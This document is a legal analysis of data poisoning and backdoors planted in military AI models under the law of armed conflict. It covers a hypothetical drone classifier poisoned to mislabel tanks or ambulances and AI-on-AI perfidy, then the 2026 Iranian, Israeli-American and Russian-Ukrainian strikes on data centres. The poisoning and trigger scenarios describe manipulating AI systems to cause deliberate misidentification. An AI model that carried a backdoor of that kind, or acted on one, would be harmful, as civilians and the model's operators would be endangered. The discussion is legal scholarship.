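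The military might not need a presidential finding, because in 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the covert-action rules. So the Pentagon could perhaps poison a dataset over a network on its own authority, whereas a CIA officer who recruited an engineer to do it would need the president's approval. Neither kind of authorisation makes the operation lawful under international law. Title 50 bars a finding from authorising a breach of the Constitution or an American statute, but it does not mention international law.

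Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind the US in peacetime, but he wants planners to follow its principles anyway. They would poison only systems with a military purpose, such as a model that identifies military vehicles, and only for a concrete military advantage. They would design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. He thinks this would protect American legitimacy and make it easier to move from secret preparation to open war.

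Conti admits that rivals are developing the same methods. A poisoned American system might misread terrain, mistake friendly troops for the enemy or give urgent supplies a low priority. An enemy might also keep using a weapon the US had poisoned if it still did enough damage. If that weapon then killed civilians, the enemy could look for traces of interference and blame the US. Conti treats this mainly as a danger to America's reputation, which the US should manage with careful targeting and information campaigns. It is also a legal problem, because the US might in fact be responsible for the deaths.

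### Harm prepared in peacetime

Samuel White argues in a January 2026 essay in Articles of War that the law of armed conflict handles poisoned data reasonably well once a war has begun, and that the serious difficulty comes earlier. He compares poisoning data to poisoning the petrol for an armoured vehicle. Poisoned petrol usually takes effect soon afterwards and harms few civilians, whereas poisoned data may do nothing for years and then cause harm through a system that acts automatically. The harm may also spread through shared datasets to medical or relief work that the saboteur never meant to affect.

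In White's view, the law of armed conflict does not cover an act committed before a war, even if the harm it causes appears during the war. Human rights law applies in peacetime, but it is hard to enforce against a state acting abroad, and it protects individuals rather than the reliability of an army's software. A state may therefore escape the rules on attacks by acting shortly before a war begins.

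The gap is narrower for a backdoor. A saboteur who plants one in peacetime still has to trigger it, and the law of armed conflict covers that act if it happens during the war. Poison without a trigger is harder to deal with, because the saboteur does nothing after planting it. Landmines are a closer parallel than petrol. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, records a general feeling that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. By that reasoning, a poisoned model might become an attack when a war puts it into service. But the victim's army chooses to use a model and can test it first, while a mine explodes without any decision by that army.

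White also says that Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, concluded that the subject falls within a legal gap, but her own text hardly supports this. In *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), she reports on a panel about cyber operations that use AI. The panel thought AI makes states' existing duties more complex but may not change how the law applies. She concludes that, for now, "the question is not where the law is lacking" but whether states will make the effort to apply it. She mentions data poisoning only as a danger to a state's own systems. She was writing about wartime, though, so her conclusion doesn't contradict White's point about peacetime.

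### The Martens Clause

White would use the Martens Clause to fill the gap. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, introduced it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The modern version, in Additional Protocol I, provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants keep the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

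Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. At the least, it prevents a warring state from arguing that it may do anything the treaties don't mention. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the principle of humanity in the same way. This limit is the opposite of the *Lotus* presumption behind Corn and Jensen's view of peacetime sabotage.

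White would ask whether the saboteur could foresee the harm, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone could reverse or control the damage. He concedes that these questions would not produce precise rules or help a victim find out who was responsible.

The orthodox view, as White acknowledges, is that the clause doesn't apply before a conflict exists, because it is part of the law of armed conflict. He replies that the text refers to "cases not covered" and not to war as such, and that the International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. But that part of the opinion concerned the use of nuclear weapons in war, so it supports applying the clause to new technology, but not to peacetime. The text also refers to combatants, who exist only in a war.

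The *Corfu Channel* case gives White better support. Besides ruling on British minesweeping, the court held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, which had killed British sailors. The two countries were not at war. The court relied on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", so it did not need the Martens Clause. However, Albania's duty was to warn others of a danger it knew about, and a saboteur who gave a warning would ruin the operation. The case is a weak basis for banning all poisoning of military data, but a stronger argument against leaving in place a fault that will predictably kill civilians.

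### Whether loss of function is an attack

Once a war has begun, a party's legal duties depend largely on whether its operation is an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A party that carries out an attack must check its target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions to reduce it. Most of these duties do not apply to other operations, though the party must still take constant care to spare civilians.

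Lawyers generally judge whether an operation is violent by its effects, so malware that makes a generator explode can be an attack. The Tallinn experts count an operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. They disagreed about operations that only stop something from working. According to Bobenrieth, the majority would count a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts.

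The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, goes further. It considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code. The practical reason, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), is that cyber operations in recent wars have cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted banking and water supplies. The ICRC counts disabled services and damaged data among the most important digital threats to civilians, even when there is no physical damage. It asks governments to discuss the legal limits in more depth, which suggests that not all of them have accepted its view.

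Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack" in a published position on cyber operations, but most states have said nothing about it. Of the 24, six took a narrow view based on physical harm, 12 took a wider one, and six left the question open.

The national statements in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* differ widely on which cyber operations count as attacks. Israel counts only those expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, though the harm may be indirect. Shutting down the electricity at a military airfield may be an attack if an aircraft can be expected to crash as a result. France considers whether the targeted system still provides the service for which its owner installed it. Even a temporary failure can be enough if the enemy has to do something to restore the system, such as reinstalling a network. Costa Rica includes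 ransomware, even though the owner may later recover the locked data.

Even the count of states on each side depends partly on interpretation. New Zealand refers to loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", meaning an attack by physical force. CCDCOE lists it among the states with a wide view, but Biggio and Kastelic take the phrase to mean permanent loss and put New Zealand on the narrow side. The American position does not fit clearly into either group. The test in the Pentagon's law of war manual is whether the same effects, if caused by physical means, would be a use of force under the UN Charter.

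A poisoned model is a difficult case because the computer keeps running. Under Israel's test, poisoning a model so that it recognises fewer tanks is an attack only if the saboteur could expect physical harm to follow. Under the French test, it could be an attack even without physical harm, because a targeting system that can't find targets has arguably stopped providing its service, and the owner would have to retrain it.

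### Whether data is an object

The law protects civilian objects from attack. If data is an object, deleting or altering it can count as damage, even when the machine is unharmed. The view that data is not an object relies on the 1987 commentary, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that "object" does not yet include data.

According to Biggio and Kastelic, only 11 states have taken a position on whether data is an object under the law of war. Seven say it is, two (Israel and Denmark) say it is not, and two want further study. Israel and Denmark would still treat an operation against data as an attack if it would foreseeably harm people or physical things. The ICRC calls the general question unresolved, but argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected would defeat the purpose of the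 law.

Suppose an army uses a set of satellite images to find vehicles, and a relief agency uses a copy to find passable roads. On the wide view, the army's copy may be a lawful target, but the agency's copy is a civilian object. A saboteur would have to aim at the army's copy and count any damage to the agency's copy as civilian harm. On the narrow view, corrupting the agency's copy is an attack only if the saboteur can expect physical consequences, such as an aid lorry driving onto a collapsed bridge. White's concern about shared datasets is therefore much easier to turn into a legal claim in countries that treat data as an object.

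The wide view can also favour cyber operations. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that strikes a power grid and deletes data in two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. Under the narrow view, the operation is an attack only if it causes physical damage. Under the wide view, it is an attack even without such damage, and it would be unlawful if the malware spread uncontrollably through both sets of data. But a commander who could delete only the military data might have to do that instead of destroying the building that holds it, because deletion would put fewer civilians in danger.

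### Which side is the attacker

When a weapon with poisoned AI kills somebody, one side fired it and the other corrupted it. Kwik worries that each will call the other the attacker, so that neither checks the target or considers nearby civilians. He proposes a test based on foreseeable harm, in which the case for treating the interfering side as an attacker is stronger the more clearly it can foresee violence and the more control it has over that violence.

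He starts from the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. It says that someone who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The same applies to someone who only partly interferes with the weapon, if they choose the target or intend the weapon to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the Manual suggests that they may have failed in their duty of care, but it leaves the legal duties of an attacker with the weapon's owner.

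Kwik would also treat the saboteur as an attacker in that last case. He argues that people often can't see manipulation of an AI system, so even a careful owner may not discover it before somebody dies. This is a good reason to put duties on the saboteur, the only one who knows about the fault. But this approach relies on evidence of what the saboteur knew, which is hard to get.

Intent is easier to judge when the saboteur wants a specific mistake. If he makes a weapon fire on its own army, he is attacking that army and must consider any civilians nearby, and if he makes it fire on civilians, he is attacking them. But sometimes he only wants the enemy to waste ammunition and does not care what it hits. Kwik's example is the false intelligence Britain fed Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect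 their military sites, not to have homes destroyed. Under Kwik's test, a saboteur who caused similar mistakes through AI could be an attacker if he foresaw them.

A saboteur might instead make the model worse in general, hoping that the enemy will lose faith in it, which is close to one of the benefits Conti expects. Even without a chosen victim, this can endanger many civilians, because civilian vehicles usually far outnumber tanks. If a model examines 100 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, and poisoning makes it misjudge an extra 1% of each, the saboteur has hidden one tank and put 100 civilian vehicles at risk. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would be similar in most cities.

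Kwik thinks ordinary poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack. Someone who makes a model slightly more aggressive a month before its use can't know where the enemy will send it, so he can't sensibly estimate the civilian harm. Someone who uses a backdoor chooses when it takes effect and usually what it does.

A saboteur whose operation counts as an attack must verify that the weapon will strike lawful targets and reduce the danger to civilians, for example by using the trigger only when few civilians are nearby. He must not go ahead if he expects excessive civilian harm. That last rule doesn't apply if the operation is not an attack, but he must still distinguish between civilians and military targets, take constant care to spare civilians, and avoid perfidy and the use of human shields.

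In either case, the weapon's owner must still monitor the system, step in when something goes wrong and try to make the system resistant to interference. The saboteur's violation doesn't excuse the owner's carelessness, but Kwik holds the owner responsible only for manipulation it could have foreseen and identified.

### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I permits armies to deceive each other with ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that trust. A soldier commits perfidy if he pretends to surrender and then shoots. Price (2020) stresses that the deception is a crime only if it is used to cause death or injury. The US and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and dispute how far its ban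 extends beyond killing and injuring.

It is less clear whether anyone can betray the trust of a machine. The Tallinn experts considered an attacker who kills an enemy commander by sending his pacemaker signals that appear to come from a legitimate medical source. Most thought this could be perfidy, even though the signals deceive the device and not the commander. Price rejects that view. In 2024, Kwik also preferred to read perfidy as requiring the deception of a human, arguing that a machine only executes its programming and can't be fooled into believing anything.

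He has since taken the other side. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), he, White and Dora Velenczei describe a hypothetical convoy that an enemy's AI system classifies as medical. The system advises against firing, and minutes later the convoy releases armed drones that kill the defenders. The essay argues that this is perfidy if the convoy's designers meant to exploit the enemy's restraint. That could be true even if the convoy's signals look like random noise to a person, provided the system has learned to associate them with medical vehicles.

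The argument rests on the purpose of the ban. An army that programs its weapons to spare ambulances makes itself vulnerable to anyone who can imitate one. If the law allowed such imitation, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore the signs of protected status. This argument is more persuasive than the literal reading, because a human commander relies on the machine's answer even if he never sees the false signal. A criminal court might still hesitate, since judges interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and the Protocol refers to leading an adversary "to believe".

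A separate rule bans the misuse of protected emblems, such as the red cross. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* tests several wartime cyber deceptions against both rules. The emblem rule fits poisoning less well, because a false label inside the enemy's model doesn't display an emblem to anyone.

### A poisoned vehicle classifier

Suppose State A and State B are at war. State B's armed drones use an AI model to sort vehicles and fire at anything it labels as a tank. State A poisons the training data for the next version of the model. The table compares three possible results.

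| Effect on B's model | Is the poisoning an attack by A? | Ruse or perfidy? | Who answers for the dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It labels A's tanks "unknown vehicle" | Probably not | Lawful ruse | Nobody, if A's tanks kill only B's soldiers in lawful combat |
| It labels A's tanks "ambulance" | Probably not | Arguably perfidy, if A intends the label and uses it to kill | A, if it is perfidy |
| It labels civilian ambulances "tank" | Yes, if A intends or clearly foresees the strikes | Neither | Mainly A, but B too if it should have noticed |

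In the first version, A uses poisoned data as camouflage, much as armies have long used paint and netting. The tank fire that kills B's soldiers is an attack, but a lawful one if A's tank crews follow the usual rules. Some lawyers would also call the poisoning an attack, because it weakens B's military capacity. That label would change little, since B's targeting system is military and a drone that misses tanks adds hardly any danger for civilians.

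The second version also hides the tanks, but it does so by exploiting B's obligation to spare ambulances. Kwik distinguishes a saboteur who chooses a protected label from one who would accept any label except "tank". The latter might produce the label "ambulance" without intending to abuse anybody's protection. A's claim that it had no such intent would be much weaker if its engineers had tested a copy of the model, seen the label and gone ahead. Conti suggests that enemy drones might misidentify American vehicles, but does not specify what the drones should classify them as instead. A planner would have to settle this first, because feigning civilian status is also a form of perfidy.

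In the third version, A may hope that B will waste its missiles or lose public support. A has directed violence at ambulance crews through B's weapons, and the people who planned the operation could be liable for war crimes. The operation can't be a lawful ruse, because a ruse must not break any other rule, and the law gives ambulances special protection. It isn't perfidy either, because perfidy means making a dangerous thing look protected, and A has instead made ambulances look dangerous.

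B's share of the responsibility depends on what it could have known. If an operator was watching the video and could see red crosses on the vehicles, he should have cancelled the strike, regardless of the model's output. B has a better defence if the drones fired by themselves and the model had passed careful tests. But Bobenrieth's panel expected commanders to look out for AI that behaves in unintended ways, so although B might have an excuse for hitting one ambulance, it would have little excuse for letting the strikes continue until the drones had hit five.

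Suppose that A poisoned the data a year before the war. The first version still needs no legal excuse under the law of armed conflict. In the second, A's tanks exploit the false label during the war, so A could probably still be charged with perfidy despite the early date. The date matters most in the third version. If A had planted a backdoor, it would commit the attack when it used the trigger, but without a backdoor, A did everything before the law of armed conflict applied, which is the case that troubles White.

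Kwik's doubts about foreseeing distant harm are less relevant here, because A knows exactly which mistake the drones will make, though not when. Once war begins, A's commanders also have a duty of constant care towards civilians. B could argue that commanders who know about the fault and let the drones kill ambulance crews breach this duty. It's uncertain whether staying silent counts as conducting a military operation, but together with *Corfu Channel* this is probably B's best argument.

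B would also have to prove that the sabotage happened. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical evidence. A hidden trigger that makes the model identify ambulances as tanks is very unlikely to be an accident, whereas a general loss of accuracy could come from poor training data. But B holds the model and the drones' records, and it has an obvious interest in blaming A for its own mistakes. If B won't share this evidence, outsiders may never learn whether the crews died because of sabotage or bad engineering.

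## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, suffered damage the same morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran was retaliating against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. The law of armed conflict therefore applied, and the main legal question is when an army may destroy a commercial data centre.

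### What the drones hit

Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the UAE and caused a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon now described two sites in the UAE as "directly struck". The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

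Accounts differ on how the Bahrain site was damaged. Amazon said a drone had struck close by and damaged its infrastructure, while RUSI blames debris from a nearby strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis, says it is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was meant for something else. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had targeted the facility because Amazon supports the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The Guard may have been presenting accidental damage as deliberate. If it aimed at the data centre, it needed good grounds to believe the centre was a lawful target, whereas if it aimed at a military site next door, it only had to weigh the likely damage to Amazon against the value of that site.

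AWS divides each region into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. With two zones down at once, the usual backup arrangements failed. Three large banks in the UAE, two payments companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages. The UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March.

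A drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, according to a Financial Times report cited by NDTV. NDTV also cites a claim by Iranian state media that Iran attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. Iran had also claimed to have targeted Microsoft's facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages. In April, Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took its whole cloud region there offline.

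On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. It said most customers had already moved (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. A few drones had disabled some cloud services for more than six months and permanently destroyed some data.

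### The strikes on Tehran

American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. This claim comes from *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, two academics at Queen's University Belfast. It needs some caution because they don't name the sites.

A strike on Bank Sepah, a state-run Iranian bank, is better documented. The Jerusalem Post reported that the strike hit the bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the missile destroyed the building while the bank was processing soldiers' pay. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) reports that Iran's military headquarters called the target a bank branch and blamed Israel and the US. All these descriptions may be accurate, since one building can hold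 both a branch and a data centre. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* cites Iranian media reports that the strike killed an unspecified number of staff.

### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the US have not joined the Protocol, but Just Security treats this definition as universally accepted customary law.

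A commercial data centre isn't military by nature, so its present use must be examined first. The particular building must be serving the armed forces, and a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to show that. "Purpose" means intended future use, and Just Security would require near certainty that the armed forces were going to use the building. If a possibility were enough, every data centre with spare capacity would be a target.

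The contribution can be fairly modest. A data centre that stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs a targeting model would qualify, but one that holds only the personnel files of park rangers would not. Lawyers disagree about how closely the data centre's work must relate to the fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual says the contribution need not be direct, while a study group of the International Law Association calls for a close link.

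This disagreement affects whether Bank Sepah's data centre was a lawful target. The bank pays much of Iran's military, and the US had previously imposed sanctions on it for financing the defence ministry, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. On the stricter view, the data centre was probably a civilian object unless it also had other military uses, because running a payroll doesn't directly help forces to fight. The US takes a broader view that includes objects which sustain an enemy's ability to fight, and in 2016 its aircraft bombed the Islamic State's cash stores in Iraq. On that view, the data centre was probably a lawful target. Iran could use the same reasoning to justify attacks on American companies that help to pay for the war.

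The attacker must also expect a definite military advantage from the strike, and a data centre's past military use doesn't provide one. If a data centre trained a military model last year and the army now runs the model elsewhere, bombing the data centre doesn't disable the model. A data centre still training a military model is different, because destroying it would delay a model the enemy means to use. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war, but frightening investors and inconveniencing bank customers are not military advantages.

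### Whether armed forces used the sites

The US military uses Amazon's cloud. AWS is one of four suppliers under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and RUSI says it hosts Maven, an AI system the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. Iranian state media said the sites were legitimate targets because US forces were using Anthropic's Claude, hosted on AWS, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Just Security cites reports that Claude remained in use during the campaign and presumes that it relied on Amazon's data centres. But AWS has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries, by Moffet and Travers' count, and none of this evidence shows that the military's work ran on those in the UAE or Bahrain.

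American rules make it less likely that the military work was done at Amazon's Gulf sites. The Pentagon's cloud suppliers must store its data inside the US, unless the data is on Defense Department premises or the appropriate official authorises another location. The Gulf sites were not on American bases, and nobody has disclosed such an authorisation. However, the rule concerns storage, and armed forces like to have computers nearby because AI used in combat has to respond quickly. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf sites is therefore more likely to have involved running AI than storing data. Running AI there would still have required the military to send its data to the Gulf, at least briefly.

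Other armed forces could have been customers. Israel's military intelligence reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in September 2025. Iran's bombing also made the UAE and Bahrain parties to an armed conflict with Iran, so work for their own forces could have made the data centres military objectives. Abuwasel notes that governments increasingly require sensitive public data to stay inside the country, including data held by defence contractors. Local military use is therefore at least as plausible as American use, but there is no public evidence of either.

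The legality of the strikes depends more on what Iran knew at the time than on what investigators might find later. On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the US used these sites for military work, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they keep each client's data. Iranian state television said that the Guard had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this means that Iran attacked before it knew whether the sites were lawful targets. In that case, the strikes were unlawful even if a military customer was using the sites.

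### Lost banking against a movable military advantage

If the US was running military AI at one of the sites and Iran had good evidence of it, the site would be a dual-use object, which serves both soldiers and civilians. Iran could lawfully attack it only if the attack met the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

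People in the UAE mainly noticed that they couldn't use their banking apps, make payments or order food. These disruptions carry little legal weight. According to Just Security, an attacker need not consider lost access to a bank account unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The loss of a hospital's systems would count if patients could be expected to suffer. The law is unsettled on whether loss of function counts when nobody is hurt, and on whether lost data counts as damage to an object.

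The US and Israel treat an indivisible dual-use building as a single military objective, so they leave the civilian servers inside it out when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC would count every server that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. The American view would favour Iran in this case, because Iran would not have to count the destruction of banks' servers. On either view, Iran would have to consider people in the building and foreseeable physical harm elsewhere.

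The military advantage might also be small. If an army keeps copies of the same files in three data centres, destroying one of them achieves little. RUSI notes that cloud customers can move their work between regions more or less seamlessly. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that some civilian customers couldn't, because the law required local banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country. An American military customer could probably have left more easily than an Emirati hospital, which makes a strike harder to justify.

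The case for attacking was even weaker by the time Amazon lost its second Bahrain zone in April. Amazon had spent weeks telling customers to move out, and a careful military customer would probably have done so. Iran could not have known exactly which customers remained, but it had less reason to expect a military gain than on 1 March. The consequences for civilians were also easier to foresee, because the March outages had been in the news.

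An attacker must also take feasible precautions, including checking the target, choosing the weapon or method that will do the least harm to civilians, and giving an effective warning where circumstances permit. In late March, the Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target. This was a poor warning because people couldn't tell from it which building to leave or when.

States that use or host a data centre must also do what is feasible to protect civilians from attacks, for example by keeping military data in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular ones. Israel, however, argues that private cloud companies offer computing power its own data centres can't match. If separation isn't practical, a government could at least avoid putting military work in the same place as health or banking records. The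 attacker must observe the rule of proportionality even if a government fails in these duties.

### Where the lawyers part

The commentators agree that a purely civilian data centre must not be attacked, and that there is no public evidence of military use at the Gulf sites. They also want armed forces to keep their data separate from civilian data. They disagree about how much to conclude from this.

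Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes "likely war crimes". They think the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran may also have been unlawful, but that there is too little information to decide. Just Security gives no final verdict even on the Iranian strikes, because so much depends on facts that are not public. Its caution is reasonable about war crimes, which require intent. A commander who carelessly believed that the US was using a site may have broken the law without meaning to attack a civilian object. But the argument that the Iranian strikes were unlawful is stronger than this caution suggests, because Iran has offered so little evidence that it knew what was inside the data centres.

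They also disagree about whether a shared data centre can ever lawfully be bombed. Moffet and Travers argue that such an attack may be indiscriminate, meaning that it can't be aimed at a specific military objective, because a bomb can't pick out the military servers. They rely on a Tallinn Manual rule about cyberattacks that treat several clearly separate military targets as one. But if the same machines do both military and civilian work, there may be no separate targets to pick out. Proportionality seems a better test for such a building, and it could still forbid the attack.

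Abuwasel is more pessimistic about the protection private companies have. He cites a British telegraph company whose undersea cables the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the US owed the company no compensation. But the company's agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages, so its cables were plainly useful to the enemy. The ruling would help Iran much more if there were evidence that Amazon's Gulf sites did similar work for Iran's enemies.

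### The same outage caused by code

If Iranian hackers had instead shut down the same servers and erased the same data without damaging any equipment, the operation might not have counted as an attack on the narrow view, which requires physical harm. Iran would then only have had to take constant care to spare civilians. On the wide view, Iran would still have had to show that the servers were a military objective.

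If the operation did count as an attack, some of the rules would be harder to satisfy, because a hacker can often disable one customer's servers and leave the rest running. Iran could rely less on the American and Israeli view of dual-use buildings, which applies most clearly when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the others. The duty to take precautions would also weigh against shutting down a whole data centre to stop one military customer.

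Hackers might also know more about the target, because once inside the network they could look for military work before deciding what to disable. The Guard's stated aim of identifying the role of the data centres makes little sense for a drone strike but would be normal for espionage. If the hackers found only banks and delivery companies, Iran could no longer say it had been unsure whether the data centres did military work.

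Iran's bombardment plainly started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. If its only hostile act against them had instead been a cyber operation that damaged nothing, lawyers would have argued about whether the law of armed conflict applied. Iran could also have denied responsibility for a cyber operation, which it could not easily do for a drone strike it had claimed.

Bank Sepah suffered something close to both versions. On 10 March, the day before the missile strike, an apparent cyberattack disrupted its services and those of another state bank, Bank Melli. Online banking was still down at both banks after the missile hit. Bank Sepah's customers might hardly have noticed the difference between the cyberattack and the missile strike, but the missile destroyed a building and reportedly killed staff. Whoever fired it had a duty to show that the bank was a military objective, while on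 the narrow view, whoever carried out the cyber operation may have had no such duty.

### AI plans in the Gulf

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI, according to the Middle East Institute. At least half would be at the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a 5-gigawatt project led by the Emirati company G42. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first phase, Stargate UAE, as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

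The UAE is now reconsidering the project's design. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report of 11 September carried by the Straits Times, cites six people familiar with the matter. Most of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

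Moving military data into mountains would help protect civilian customers, as long as the rest of the campus stayed civilian. Dispersing the project across several sites would limit the damage from a single strike and make the project harder to sabotage in the way MAIM envisages, but it would require more guards, power connections and spare equipment.

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in October that construction on more than $100 billion of major projects had continued without broad stoppages, despite sharply higher insurance costs. G42's data centre division expected to deliver Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

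The Middle East Institute concludes that Iran failed to frighten investors away. That is a fair description of projects already under way, but it is too early to tell whether it will hold for new ones. An adviser quoted in The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026) said that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that they are "soft targets" and expensive to protect.

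A ceasefire in April halted the main fighting, but Iran and the US still exchange occasional strikes. In October, Iran renewed its threats. Mohsen Rezaei, head of its Supreme National Security Council, said it would hit data centres, AI facilities, undersea cables and oil infrastructure in seven Gulf countries if the US and Israel resumed their attacks, according to Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026). The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that give money, land or energy to AI companies helping Iran's enemies.

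Rezaei said in October that economic infrastructure supporting military operations against Iran should not be safe from retaliation. This resembles a legal argument, though he would still have to show what each site contributed to those operations. By 30 November he was describing a different aim, telling CNN that attacks on American data centres under construction in the region could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). An unfinished data centre has no present military use, and causing a stock market crash is not a military advantage.

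He probably also exaggerated what Iran could achieve. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that Gulf air defences have intercepted attacks, and that the International Energy Agency expects the US to have around half of the world's data centre market by 2030. But Iran can make the Gulf a more expensive place to build without causing a depression, just by persuading insurers and company boards that it might strike again.

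## Ukrainian and Russian strikes on data centres in 2026

In autumn 2026, Russia and Ukraine began destroying each other's data centres. Russia struck first, hitting sites in Kyiv in September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and then sites owned by Sberbank and VK. Amazon, whose data centres Iran targeted in March, can order new chips freely, but Yandex trains its AI models on American chips that export controls make hard for any Russian company to replace.

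### Russia's September campaign

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says the Russian campaign began in mid-September. It thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

On 23 September, a strike on a data centre disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The next day Russia destroyed a centre that the hosting company MiroHost relied on, as Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports. On 25 September, a drone hit an office building with a data centre inside and killed at least four people (Antena 3's *Rusia a început să atace centrele de date și furnizorii de internet* (2026)). A day later, a second strike on the telecoms company Cosmonova disabled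 its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

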